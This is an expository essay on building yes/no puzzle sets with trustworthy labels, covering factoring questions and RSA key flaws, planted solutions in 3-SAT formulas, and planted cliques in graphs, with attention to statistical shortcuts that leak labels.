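Some questions about a number's factors are easy to answer even when nobody can find the factors. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. If two primes leave the same remainder, their product leaves 1, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9. If they leave different remainders, the product leaves 3. A number's last two digits determine its remainder. RSA-260 ends in 99, so it leaves 3, and anyone could tell that its two prime factors leave different remainders before Lu found them. The factors end in 81 and 79, which leave 1 and 3.

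"The two primes leave the same remainder when divided by 4" is a useless test statement because the product's remainder shows whether it is true. "The smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1" is better because the product's remainder doesn't reveal the smaller prime's.

Last digits work the same way. For primes above 5, the last digit of the product allows four pairs of endings:

| Product ends in | Endings of the smaller and larger prime |
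|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, 9 and 9 |
| 3 | 1 and 3, 3 and 1, 7 and 9, 9 and 7 |
| 7 | 1 and 7, 7 and 1, 3 and 9, 9 and 3 |
| 9 | 1 and 9, 9 and 1, 3 and 3, 7 and 7 |

Each row contains every possible ending of the smaller prime exactly once, so with randomly drawn primes, the product's last digit gives almost no information about whether the smaller prime ends in 3. But statements about both primes are risky, because the product's last digit and the ending of one prime determine the ending of the other. "The two primes end in the same digit" is always false if the product ends in 3 or 7, and true about half the time if it ends in 1 or 9. Someone who looks only at the product's last digit can label 75% of these statements correctly.

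The size of the product can also leak the label. Suppose the generator draws both primes between 1 and 2, in units of 10²⁹⁹, and asks whether the smaller one is above 1.293. The answer is "yes" half the time. If both primes are above 1.293, their product is above 1.293² = 1.67 (in units of 10⁵⁹⁸), so a smaller product means "no". If the smaller prime is at most 1.293, the product is at most 2 × 1.293 = 2.59, so a larger product means "yes". These two cases settle about 47% of the questions. Someone who answers "yes" whenever the product is above 2.24, and "no" otherwise, will be right about 86% of the time.

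The labels were already balanced, so to remove this leak the generator also has to give "yes" and "no" instances products of the same size. It can choose a target size T, draw the smaller prime p from either side of the limit, and then draw the larger prime from a narrow range around T/p.

Cryptographers use another question that avoids these problems, which is whether a number x is a square modulo N. It is if the square of some whole number leaves the same remainder as x when divided by N. For example, 6 is a square modulo 3,551, because 495² = 245,025 = 69 × 3,551 + 6. If N is a product of two odd primes and x shares no factor with N, then x is a square modulo N exactly when it is a square modulo both primes. The generator has the primes, so it can check this quickly.

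The generator still has to choose the false examples carefully. A quick calculation, the Jacobi symbol, shows whether x is a square modulo exactly one of the two primes, without using the factors. Two thirds of the non-squares are of this kind, including 7 for N = 3,551. The generator should use only numbers that are non-squares modulo both primes, such as 2. Cryptographers generally assume that, when N is a product of large random primes, no fast program can tell these non-squares from squares noticeably better than by guessing. This assumption is stronger than the one behind the previous section's range questions, which rules out a fast program that gets every answer right but not one that does well on many of them.

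### Counting prime factors

The statement "this number is the product of exactly two primes" needs false examples with more or fewer prime factors. An obvious source is random whole numbers, but the generator must know how many prime factors each one has, and it can't factor a random 300-digit number to find out. Kalai (2003), in *Generating Random Factored Numbers, Easily*, gives a method for drawing a uniformly random number together with its factorization. Programming Praxis' *Generating Random Factored Numbers, Easily* (2018) sets out all the steps. To draw a number between 1 and M:

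1. Draw a whole number between 1 and M, then one between 1 and the number just drawn, and so on until the draw is 1.
2. Multiply together all the primes in the list, including repeats. Call the product r.
3. If r is greater than M, start again.
4. Otherwise, output r and its primes with probability r/M, and start again if this fails.

With M = 20, the list might be 18, 5, 3, 1. The primes are 5 and 3, so r = 15, and the program keeps it with probability 15/20. The list 14, 7, 7, 3, 1 gives r = 147, which is too large because it exceeds M.

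We can show that the result is uniform by starting with any prime p up to M. The first draw that is at most p is equally likely to be any number from 1 to p, so it equals p with probability 1/p. If it does, the next draw also equals p with probability 1/p. The chance that p appears exactly j times is therefore (1/p)ʲ × (1 − 1/p). Multiplying these chances over all the primes up to M gives each r a probability of C/r, where C is the same for every r. Keeping r with probability r/M changes this to C/M, so every number up to M is equally likely.

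The method is slow. *Generating Random Factored Gaussian Integers, Easily* explains that the length of a list and the number of lists needed both grow in proportion to log M, so the number of primality tests grows as (log M)². For M = 10³⁰⁰, it needs roughly 850,000 tests, compared with about 700 for drawing two 300-digit primes. Eric Bach's older method is faster by a factor of about log M but more complicated. It picks a power of a prime, calls itself to make a smaller factored number, and multiplies the two. As Wikipedia's *Bach's algorithm* explains, it then rejects some of the results so that the rest are uniformly distributed.

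However, numbers drawn in this way are poor false examples to pair with products of two large primes. About 60% of them are divisible by 2 or 5, which the last digit shows, and about 92% have a prime factor below 1,000. A product of two 300-digit primes has no such factor. A model could label nearly all the statements correctly by trying a few small divisors, without counting any large factors.

One fix is to compare products of two 300-digit primes with products of three 200-digit primes, matching the products in size. No number in either group has a small factor, and no publicly known method can quickly count the prime factors of such a number without finding them.

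Alternatively, the generator can use Kalai's method for both true and false examples by asking a question such as "does this number have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats?" The answer is yes for about half of large numbers. Dividing out the small primes settles the question only if what remains is 1 or a prime. For 300-digit numbers and primes below a million, this happens about 4% of the time.

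### Traces of the program that chose the primes

Even two random-looking primes can show which program drew them. Švenda, Nemec and colleagues generated over 60 million RSA key pairs with 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcard, and tried to identify the source from the product alone. They found seven design choices that leave visible traces in it:

- setting the highest bits of the primes directly
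- constructing primes with special properties instead of drawing them uniformly
- rejecting a prime p if p − 1 has small factors
- accepting only primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4
- restricting the length of the primes
- keeping one prime, or neither, after rejecting a pair
- using some other, undisclosed algorithm that produces unusual statistics.

Their classifier is a lookup table. It takes six of the product's leading bits, its second-lowest bit, its remainder when divided by 3, and its length, and looks up how often each source produced that combination in a training set. Sources with similar statistics share one of 13 groups. Given a single product, the classifier ranked the correct group in its top three more than 73% of the time on average, compared with 23% for three random guesses. Given ten products from the same source, its first choice was correct in more than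 85% of cases.

Some of these traces come from mistakes. The GNU Crypto library had a faulty Miller–Rabin test that accepted only primes leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so their products all leave a remainder of 1. The version of OpenSSL in the study rejected any p for which p − 1 was divisible by an odd prime up to 17,863. Its primes therefore leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and their products always leave a remainder of 1.

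These traces are source fingerprints, and they are harmless if the true and false statements use products from the same program and concern something that the trace doesn't affect. If a researcher took the numbers for true statements from OpenSSL and the numbers for false ones from another library, their remainders when divided by 3 would help to predict the label. A fingerprint can also reveal the label when all the numbers come from one program. With OpenSSL's primes, "the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3" is always true, and the same sentence with 1 in place of 2 is always false.

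A puzzle generator can avoid most of these traces by drawing both primes uniformly and discarding both if their product has the wrong length. Švenda and colleagues found that keeping one of them biases the size of the product.

### Flaws that make the product easy to factor

Other flaws let an outsider recover the primes. The best known began as an unexplained fingerprint. Švenda and colleagues noticed that a smartcard made by Infineon produced primes with unusual remainders. A year later Nemec, Sýs and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found the reason and named the flaw ROCA after their title. Every prime had the form

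p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes, "mod M" means the remainder on division by M, and only k and a vary. The formula saves time because it never produces a number with a small factor, but it also greatly restricts the possible primes. An affected product always leaves a remainder of 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37, while an ordinary one can leave any of 36 remainders. This makes the flaw easy to detect.

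To exploit it, an attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder when p is divided by M. If the guess is right, a method developed by Don Coppersmith can then quickly find the rest of p. Nemec and colleagues reduced the number of guesses by replacing M with a smaller number that divides it, and estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take less than 100 processor-years in the worst case. *When RSA Fails* (Nikzad and Atas, 2024) reports that the flaw affected more than 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

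A product is also easy to factor if its primes are too close together. Pierre de Fermat's method tries whole numbers upward from the square root of the product until it finds one whose square exceeds the product by another square. For 3,551 the first number to try is 60, and 60² − 3,551 = 49 = 7², so the factors are 60 − 7 = 53 and 60 + 7 = 67. Two independently drawn 300-digit primes are almost never close enough for this to be practical, but they could be if a generator draws both from a very narrow range to hide their sizes.

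Reusing a prime is worse, because if two products share a prime, Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor finds it almost at once, however long the numbers are. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. For 3,551 = 53 × 67 and 3,763 = 53 × 71, the remainders are 212, 159, 53 and 0, and the last nonzero remainder, 53, is the shared prime. In 2012, two research groups found many internet keys with shared primes. This happened because some devices generated their keys just after starting up, before they had collected enough unpredictable data, and so drew the same primes as other devices.

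Even with good random numbers, products will share primes if the generator reuses them on purpose. Kadianakis and colleagues checked 3.7 million keys from Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, and found 3,557 long-term keys with shared primes. They attributed all but two to one research group, whose tool had generated several thousand primes in advance and multiplied them in different combinations. Someone generating a large puzzle set might do the same to save time. With a pool of 1,000 primes, the program could make 499,500 different products, but anyone who compared them could factor them all. Comparing every pair of Tor keys separately would have taken over three years, but a faster algorithm that processes the whole collection together took less than 20 minutes.

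## Satisfiability: hiding an assignment in a formula

### Naive planting and the majority vote

The simplest way to plant a solution in a 3-SAT formula is to choose an assignment of true or false to each variable, generate random clauses, and discard those the assignment violates. The resulting formula reveals a lot about the assignment. A clause on three given variables can have eight sign patterns, from all plain to all negated, and the planted assignment violates exactly one of them. The other seven patterns contain 21 literals, of which the assignment makes 12 true. A literal in the finished formula therefore agrees with the planted assignment with probability 12/21 = 4/7, instead of 1/2.

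An outsider can exploit this with a majority vote, setting each variable to true if it appears plain more often than negated. At a clause density of 4.25, close to the point where random formulas stop having solutions, a variable appears 3 × 4.25 = 12.75 times on average. About 7.3 of these appearances agree with the planted assignment and 5.5 disagree, a lead of 1.8. The lead has a standard deviation of √12.75 = 3.6 across variables, so the vote is right for about 70% of them, counting a tie as half right. The average lead grows in proportion to the density, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the density, so the vote gets about 87% of the variables right at density 20 and over 99% at density 100.

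Detecting that a formula has a planted solution takes even fewer clauses. Berthet (2014) proved in *Optimal Testing for Planted Satisfiability Problems* that a number of clauses proportional to √n is enough, where n is the number of variables. His test compares the signs of variables that appear more than once. Two appearances of the same variable have the same sign half the time in a random formula, but with probability (4/7)² + (3/7)² = 25/49, or about 51%, in a naively planted one.

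That small excess is easy to detect over a whole formula. A formula with 500 variables and 3,000 clauses contains about 81,000 pairs of appearances of the same variable. If a program adds 1 for each matching pair and subtracts 1 for each mismatched pair, the total averages 0 for random formulas, with a standard deviation of about 285, and about 1,650 for naively planted ones. A cutoff between these averages would label over 99% of formulas correctly, so a dataset with naively planted "yes" formulas and random "no" formulas has a severe label leak.

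### Hiding an assignment and its complement

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore proposed a simple fix in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*. Their generator keeps a clause only if both the chosen assignment and its complement, which reverses every variable, satisfy it. Each clause must then contain at least one true and one false literal. The six remaining sign patterns have 18 literals, 9 of them true, so the majority vote gives no information about the assignment.

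The second solution also gives the generator more labels. The two planted assignments disagree on every variable, so no variable is frozen, and the statement "b is true in every solution" is false for every variable b.

Achlioptas and colleagues compared these formulas with naively planted ones and with random ones with no planted solution. One of their solvers, zChaff, is a DPLL solver, which sets variables one at a time, works out what each choice forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. At densities from 20 to 60, zChaff needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer branchings on naively planted formulas than on random ones. On formulas with two planted assignments, it searched almost as much as on random formulas, which have no solution at these densities.

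All three kinds were about equally hard for Satz, another DPLL solver. Satz always tries "false" before "true", so it never follows the majority and doesn't benefit from the bias. So an artifact can make a formula easy for one solver and leave it hard for another.

WalkSAT, by contrast, starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips a variable in some violated clause. On formulas with 10,000 variables and densities below the satisfiability threshold, it took the same number of flips with two planted assignments as with none. Near density 4.2, it failed to solve either kind of formula within 100 million flips. It found a solution much more easily when Achlioptas and colleagues started it from an assignment that agreed with one of the planted solutions on 75% of variables, because the attractions toward the two solutions cancel only near the midpoint between them.

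WalkSAT eventually drifts away from the midpoint between the planted solutions. In a clause with one or two true literals, any two literals have the same truth value only a third of the time. Once a few variables happen to match one planted solution, this correlation makes their neighbours more likely to match it too, and WalkSAT's running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

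### Weighting the clauses

In *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (2005), Jia, Moore and Strain went back to a single planted assignment and changed how often each kind of clause appears. Naive planting draws all seven surviving patterns with equal probability. Their generator weights a pattern with t true literals by qᵗ, where q < 1, so clauses with more true literals appear less often.

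The right value of q makes a literal equally likely to be true or false:

1. If the first literal is true, the other two can be anything. Each contributes a factor of 1 if false and q if true, so the total weight is q(1 + q)².
2. If the first literal is false, the other two can be anything except both false. The total weight is (1 + q)² − 1.
3. Setting these equal and simplifying gives q² + q = 1, so q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

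With this value, 57.3% of clauses have one true literal, 35.4% have two and 7.3% have three. Jia and colleagues call such formulas balanced. In tests with up to 300 variables, they were about as hard for zChaff as random formulas. At density 5.5, WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially on balanced formulas, but only polynomially on naively planted formulas and on formulas with two planted assignments.

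A third solver, survey propagation, passes messages between clauses and variables to estimate how each variable should be set. On formulas with 10,000 variables, it succeeded up to density 5.6 with naive planting and about 4.8 with two planted assignments. With balanced planting it succeeded only up to 4.25, the same limit as on random formulas.

Lowering q further makes most literals disagree with the planted assignment. Jia and colleagues call these formulas deceptive because the clauses push a solver away from the planted solution. At low densities, WalkSAT and zChaff find other solutions in the direction they are pushed. Above a certain density, those other solutions seem to disappear, and both solvers search the wrong region for an exponentially long time. With q = 0.4 and only 200 variables, WalkSAT could not practically solve formulas above density 5.

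Deceptive formulas are a poor source of trusted labels, though, because they can leak the label even when solvers run slowly on them. With q = 0.3, a literal agrees with the planted assignment only 42% of the time, a slightly stronger bias than naive planting produces. Anyone who knows this can reverse the majority vote, which recovers about 73% of the variables at density 5.5. Counting matching signs also exposes the formula, because two appearances of a variable tend to have the same sign whether the bias is toward the planted assignment or away from it.

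### Quiet planting

For some problems, a generator can plant a solution without changing the instances much. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, called such a solution quiet. Their main example is graph colouring, where the generator colours the points at random and then draws lines only between points of different colours. They showed that many properties of these graphs are quantitatively identical to those of ordinary random graphs. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012) applies the idea to formulas by reweighting, as Jia and colleagues had done.

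Naive planting picks an assignment at random and then picks clauses that it satisfies. Whether this method is quiet depends on how much the number of solutions varies between formulas. The generator produces a formula with ten solutions ten times as often as one of the same size with a single solution, because any of the ten assignments can lead to it. Berthet proves that naive planting multiplies the probability of each formula by its number of solutions, divided by the average number over all formulas. If every formula had the same number of solutions, planting would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged. If half of all formulas had one solution and half had nine, the average number of solutions would be 5 for random formulas and 8.2 for planted ones.

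In random 3-SAT, the number of solutions varies enormously. Xu and Li show in *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* that naive planting produces formulas with, on average, exponentially more solutions than random ones. The extra solutions cluster around the planted one. Near density 4.25, most solutions differ from it on about 24% of the variables, while two unrelated assignments would differ on about 50%.

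Xu and Li studied a different family of puzzles, called model RB, that does not have this problem. Each variable can take many values, and the number of values grows with the number of variables. Each constraint covers a few variables and forbids a fixed fraction of their possible combinations. One suggested benchmark has 59 variables with 26 values each and 669 constraints on pairs of variables. Each constraint forbids 169 of the 676 combinations and allows the other 507. To plant a solution, or "force" it, as Xu and Li put it, the generator only has to make sure that every constraint allows the planted pair of values.

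This barely changes the constraint. In the benchmark, the planted value of a variable appears in only about 0.25 more allowed combinations per constraint than any other value, while the count varies by about 2 by chance. In an experiment with 30 variables, forced instances took on average only 11% less time to solve than random instances with a solution. *Hiding solutions in model RB* (Zhou, 2021) proves that as the number of variables grows, forced and random instances have the same distribution of the number of solutions, even when the generator forces two solutions.

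Zhou's result applies below the threshold, where random instances almost certainly have solutions, so it is good evidence that a forced "yes" instance looks typical. "No" instances must come from above the threshold. RB puzzles also become long when written as logical formulas. With one true/false variable for each possible value of each original variable, the 59-variable benchmark needs 1,534 variables, and about 113,000 clauses just to list the forbidden combinations.

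### How many clauses expose a planted assignment

The repairs to 3-SAT remove one kind of bias and leave others. In *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013) introduced distribution complexity, which measures how many of a clause's literals must be examined together to detect the remaining bias. Each literal has the value −1 if the planted assignment makes it true and +1 if the assignment makes it false. The values at one or more chosen positions in the clause are multiplied together, and the product is averaged over all the clauses the generator might draw. The average is zero if the literals behave like independent coin tosses. The distribution complexity, r, is the smallest number of positions for which some choice gives a nonzero average.

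For naive planting, a single position averages 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7, so r = 1. The two repairs bring that average to zero but leave pairs of positions biased, so r = 2.

| How the generator draws clauses | Chance that a literal is true | Chance that two literals in a clause match | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with no planted solution | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| Naive planting | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Weighted, q = 0.3 (deceptive) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1 |
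| Assignment and its complement | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Weighted, q = 0.618 (balanced) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Odd number of true literals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 |

Known algorithms generally need about n^(r/2) clauses to use the bias. The rough reason is that one clause shows the signs of its literals but not their truth values, so an outsider has to compare clauses that share the same r variables. Among m clauses there are about m²/2 pairs, and the chance that a pair shares r variables is proportional to 1/nʳ, so such pairs start to appear when m reaches about n^(r/2). For 500 variables, this is about 22 clauses when r = 1, 500 when r = 2 and 11,200 when r = 3.

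Feldman and colleagues proved that statistical algorithms cannot do much better. These algorithms use only the answers to queries about randomly drawn clauses, never the whole list of clauses. They need nearly nʳ queries if the answers are yes or no, and about n^(r/2) queries if each has about n^(r/2) possible answers. Many standard methods are statistical algorithms, including simulated annealing, most convex optimization and many spectral methods. The bounds apply even to telling planted formulas from random ones, which is easier than finding the planted assignment and is what matters for a label leak.

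When r = 2, the required number of clauses is roughly proportional to n, as is the number of clauses in any formula of fixed density. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the two repaired versions of 3-SAT to be safe at density 6, whatever the size of the formula.

### Why parity is not enough

The obvious next step for 3-SAT is r = 3, where any two positions in a clause look like independent coin tosses. But if every clause must also contain a true literal, only one distribution is possible. Write T and F for a true and a false literal:

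1. The pattern FFF never occurs, because the planted assignment would violate that clause.
2. The first two positions are FF a quarter of the time. FFF is impossible, so FFT has probability 1/4. The same argument gives 1/4 for FTF and TFF.
3. The first two positions are FT a quarter of the time. FTF already accounts for all of this, so FTT has probability 0. The same goes for TFT and TTF.
4. The remaining quarter goes to TTT.

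Every clause therefore has an odd number of true literals, either one or three. By the same reasoning, for longer clauses with k literals each, r can equal k only if the generator follows a parity rule of this kind.

A parity rule turns each clause into an equation. If the clause (a or not-b or c) has an odd number of true literals, then an even number of a, b and c are true. Adding two such equations cancels the variables they share. For example, if an even number of a, b and c are true and an odd number of a, b and d are true, then exactly one of c and d is true. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, repeats this step until it has found every variable that the equations determine. For 500 variables it takes around 500³ = 125 million elementary steps, which a computer can do in about a second.

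It also exposes the label, because someone who suspects a parity rule can check whether the equations are consistent. For a random formula with 500 variables and 3,000 clauses, the equations have a common solution with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁰⁰. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Gaussian elimination isn't a statistical algorithm.

Feldman and colleagues note that replacing a small fraction of the clauses with random ones defeats elimination and leaves r unchanged. They conjecture that every fast algorithm then needs about n^(r/2) clauses. But in practice, the fraction can't be too small. If 1% of the clauses are random, about half of those obey the parity rule by chance, so 0.5% of the equations are wrong. An attacker could pick 500 equations, solve them, and try again if the answer is wrong. All 500 would be correct about 8% of the time, so a dozen attempts would probably be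 enough. With 10% random clauses, the same attack would need over 100 billion attempts.

With the random clauses added, the planted assignment no longer satisfies the formula, so the generator can no longer label "this formula has a solution" as true. The assignment violates about one in eight of the random clauses, or about 37 clauses in a formula of 3,000 with 10% noise.

The generator can instead change the statement. Suppose a planted formula has 500 variables and 5,000 clauses, and 10% of the clauses are random. The planted assignment violates about 62 clauses, and the generator can count them exactly. The statement "Some assignment violates at most 80 of these clauses" is almost always true for a planted formula, and the generator can discard the exceptions. For a random formula, the probability that the statement is true is below 2⁻⁹⁰.

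### Several planted solutions

*Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) extended parity planting to more than one solution. Earlier generators chose a clause's variables and its pattern of true and false literals independently. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that this can't work for many pairs of solutions, because some allowed pattern will eventually be paired with variables where it violates the second solution. Their generator therefore lets the pattern depend on the clause's variables.

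The generator uses a linear code, a tool from error correction, to supply t groups of positions in the clause. For the first group, it chooses a parity rule that guarantees a true literal for at least half of the planned solutions. The second group's rule does the same for at least half of the remaining solutions, and so on. With t groups, the generator can cover up to 2ᵗ − 1 solutions. The code must also ensure that the rules reveal nothing about any set of fewer than r positions, and the statistical bound of about n^(r/2) clauses then applies.

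For example, a well-known code with seven positions, three groups and r = 4 can plant seven solutions in formulas with seven literals per clause. A single solution planted by parity in clauses of the same length would have r = 7, so the extra solutions make the formula easier to detect. The researcher can choose how the solutions differ from one another. The generator then flips the same random set of variables in all of them, so that an outsider can't just test a list of known solutions. Gaussian elimination still breaks these formulas unless the generator adds noise.

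As with an assignment and its complement, planted solutions that disagree about a variable prove that it isn't frozen.

### "No" labels without a solver

A random formula with enough clauses almost certainly has no solution, and a short calculation bounds the probability that it has one. Any particular assignment satisfies a random three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies m independent clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ assignments to n variables, so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. The probability of at least one solution can't exceed this number. For 500 variables and 3,000 clauses (density 6), the bound is below 2⁻⁷⁷, or less than one in 10²³.

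This is called a first-moment bound. It is useful only above density 5.19, where 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ falls below 1. Random formulas with densities between about 4.27 and 5.19 almost certainly have no solution either, but the bound can't be used to show it. The bound is also weak for small formulas. With 20 variables at density 6, it only guarantees that the chance of a solution is below about 12%. For a formula that small, a program can instead try all 1,048,576 assignments.

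The generator's random bits don't prove a "no" label of this kind. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no fast program can identify most random 3-SAT formulas of a given constant density as unsatisfiable without sometimes wrongly rejecting a satisfiable one. Berthet points out that naive planting can be easy to detect even if the conjecture is true, because his test can make rare errors in both directions. A model might therefore use a statistical shortcut to label nearly every formula correctly, even if it could never prove a "no" label.

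### Combining the two kinds of formula

A researcher can build a yes/no task from planted and random formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses. The statement "some assignment satisfies this formula" is certainly true of the planted formulas and almost certainly false of the random ones. To make a matched pair, the generator can use the same list of randomly drawn variable triples for both formulas, choosing the signs by planting in one and by coin tosses in the other. Neither how often variables appear nor which ones appear together can then reveal the label.

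The signs of the literals can still reveal the hidden assignment. Below the satisfiability threshold, quiet planting can make planted formulas look like typical random ones. At density 6, above the threshold, the two groups must differ because planted formulas have solutions and typical random ones don't. The practical question is whether a program can detect the difference without solving the formula.

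A program can partly distinguish formulas made by balanced three-literal planting from random ones. A formula with 500 variables and 3,000 clauses has about 325 cases in which two clauses share a pair of variables. For each case, the program adds 1 if the two variables have matching signs in both clauses or in neither, and subtracts 1 otherwise. The total averages 0 for random formulas and 18 for balanced ones, with a standard deviation of about 18, so a cutoff halfway between the averages gives the correct label about 69% of the time. If both an assignment and its complement are planted, the average rises to 36 and the accuracy to about 84%. Making the formula larger at the same density doesn't help, because the number of shared pairs stays about the same. Longer chains of clauses contain more evidence, which a neural network trained to classify formulas might also pick up.

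Feldman and colleagues note that with longer clauses, a generator can reach r = k − 1 without a strict parity rule. With four literals per clause, for example, it can pick three of the four positions at random, give them an odd number of true literals, and set the fourth at random. The planted assignment then satisfies every clause, and any two positions look like independent coin tosses, so r = 3. Because an outsider doesn't know which three positions the generator picked, a parity equation based on a guess is wrong 37.5% of the time. This protects against simple Gaussian elimination as adding noise would, but without violating any clause.

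The matching "no" formulas need more clauses, because a random four-literal clause rules out only one assignment in 16. With 500 variables and 6,000 clauses, the first-moment bound on the chance that a random formula is satisfiable is 2⁵⁰⁰(15/16)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or less than 2⁻⁵⁸. Statistical algorithms would need more clauses than this, about 11,200 if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors. Comparing clauses that share three variables gives the correct label only about 55% of the time, and its advantage over guessing shrinks as the formula grows. The theorem covers only statistical algorithms, so a researcher would still have to run solvers and trained classifiers on the formulas before relying on them. A formula of this size may also be far too hard for a language model to solve.

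## Graph problems: planted cliques and colourings

### How large a planted clique has to be

The points of a graph are called vertices and the lines edges. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge, like the ten joined points in the first section. To plant one, a generator picks k vertices of a coin-toss random graph and adds every missing edge among them. In the planted clique problem, an outsider has to find the k vertices, or at least tell whether the graph has a planted clique.

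Random graphs contain cliques even when none is planted. In a large random graph with n vertices, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n vertices. For n = 1,000 this formula gives 20, which is too high. A random graph of that size has on average about 17 cliques with 15 vertices and 0.03 with 16, so its largest clique usually has 15. Marino and Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Hard Optimization Problems have Soft Edges*, put the increase in the largest clique's size from 15 to 16 at n = 1,239.

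| Clique size | What happens there | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2 log₂ n | largest natural clique | 15 | 33 |
| 0.61√n | the best message-passing method starts to work | 19 | 607 |
| √n | the largest eigenvalue reveals the clique | 32 | 1,000 |
| √(n ln n), times a constant | counting each vertex's edges finds the clique | 83 | 3,717 |

The easiest method uses each vertex's degree, which is its number of edges. Planting a clique raises the degrees of its members. Luděk Kučera observed in 1995 that when k is at least a constant times √(n log n), the members are the k vertices with the highest degrees.

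Spectral methods find smaller cliques. They represent the graph as a table with a row and a column for each vertex, with +1 for a pair joined by an edge and −1 for a pair without one. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly its rows follow a common pattern. For a random graph with n vertices, this eigenvalue is about 2√n. Planting a clique of k vertices raises it to about k + n/k if k is greater than √n. In a graph with 1,000 vertices, planting a clique of 100 raises the eigenvalue from about 63 to about 110, while planting a clique of 32 hardly changes it.

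In 1998, Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov used an eigenvector to find planted cliques of at least 10√n vertices in a graph of n vertices. They showed that smaller cliques can be found by guessing one member of the clique and keeping only its neighbours. This removes about half of the other vertices but none of the clique, so the ratio of the clique's size to the square root of the number of vertices grows by a factor of about 1.4. Trying every possible guess takes longer, but for cliques of any fixed fraction of √n, guessing a fixed number of members is enough. Kunisky and Mao (2026) reduced the running time in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. One of their algorithms finds cliques above 0.33√n in roughly the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices.

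If k grows more slowly than √n, for example as n^0.4, nobody knows a polynomial-time method. A slower search works in principle for any planted clique noticeably larger than the natural ones. It checks every set of about 2 log₂ n vertices and, whenever the set is a clique, collects the vertices joined to all its members. The number of sets is roughly n^(2 log₂ n), so the search takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

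### Evidence that smaller cliques are hard to find

In *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012) studied statistical algorithms, which the previous section discussed for formulas. They considered a version of the problem in which edges run only between two groups of vertices. If the planted clique has at most n^(1/2 − δ) vertices in each group, for any fixed δ above zero, these algorithms need n^(c log n) accurate queries for some constant c. This is about as slow as the quasi-polynomial search.

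The other main result concerns the sum-of-squares method, which uses convex optimization to compute an upper limit on the size of a graph's largest clique. Raising the method's degree d tightens the limit but increases the running time to about n^d. In *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016), Barak, Hopkins and colleagues proved that at any fixed degree, the limit for an ordinary random graph stays close to √n, although the largest clique has only about 2 log₂ n vertices. The method therefore can't rule out a planted clique of nearly √n vertices. Kunisky and Mao point out that the theorem leaves a narrow gap just below √n.

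These theorems cover only particular classes of algorithms, so, as with parity formulas, an algorithm outside these classes could still succeed. Barak and colleagues call such results the best available evidence that the problem is hard, and think it unlikely that anyone can derive its hardness from P ≠ NP.

Cryptographers nevertheless build on the assumption that the problem is hard. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, combined it with a second assumption to construct public-key encryption. Their version says that for some clique size n^δ, with δ below 1/2, no fast program's rate of answering "planted" is more than 33 percentage points higher on planted graphs than on random ones. This still allows a fast program to label 67% of the graphs correctly in an even mixture of the two. An encryption scheme can amplify a weak guarantee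 like this, but in a set of puzzles such a program could predict the labels better than chance.

The conjecture also gives no guarantee for a graph of any particular size. At n = 1,000, the message-passing limit of 19 vertices is only slightly above the natural clique size of 15. A random graph of this size contains only about 280 billion cliques, so a computer can go through them all. Marino and Kirkpatrick tried a greedy search on graphs with 10,000 vertices. It starts from each vertex in turn, repeatedly adds the candidate with the most remaining neighbours, and stops once it has a clique too large to be natural. It found some planted cliques with as few as 40 vertices, and a slower version found a planted clique of 35 vertices in each of the five graphs they tried.

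### Counting edges

A random graph with 1,000 vertices has 249,750 edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 353. A planted clique of 32 vertices has 496 edges, about half of which the graph would have had anyway, so planting adds about 248. Someone who answers "planted" when the count is more than 124 above average, half the number added, will be right only about 64% of the time. Planting a clique of 100 vertices adds about 2,475 edges, or seven standard deviations, and a cutoff at half that number gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. A solver can then detect the planting by counting edges, without searching for a clique.

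A generator can remove this clue by giving every graph the same number of edges. With 100 planted vertices, it would join the other pairs of vertices with probability 0.495 instead of 0.5. But each clique member would still have about 50 more neighbours than other vertices, and degrees vary by only about 16. The 100 vertices with the highest degrees would include about 85 clique members.

Marino and Kirkpatrick describe a way to plant a clique without changing the degree of any vertex. To add an edge between clique members i and j, the generator picks two unjoined vertices outside the clique, u and v, where u is a neighbour of i and v is a neighbour of j. It removes the edges i–u and j–v and adds i–j and u–v, so each of the four vertices loses one edge and gains one.

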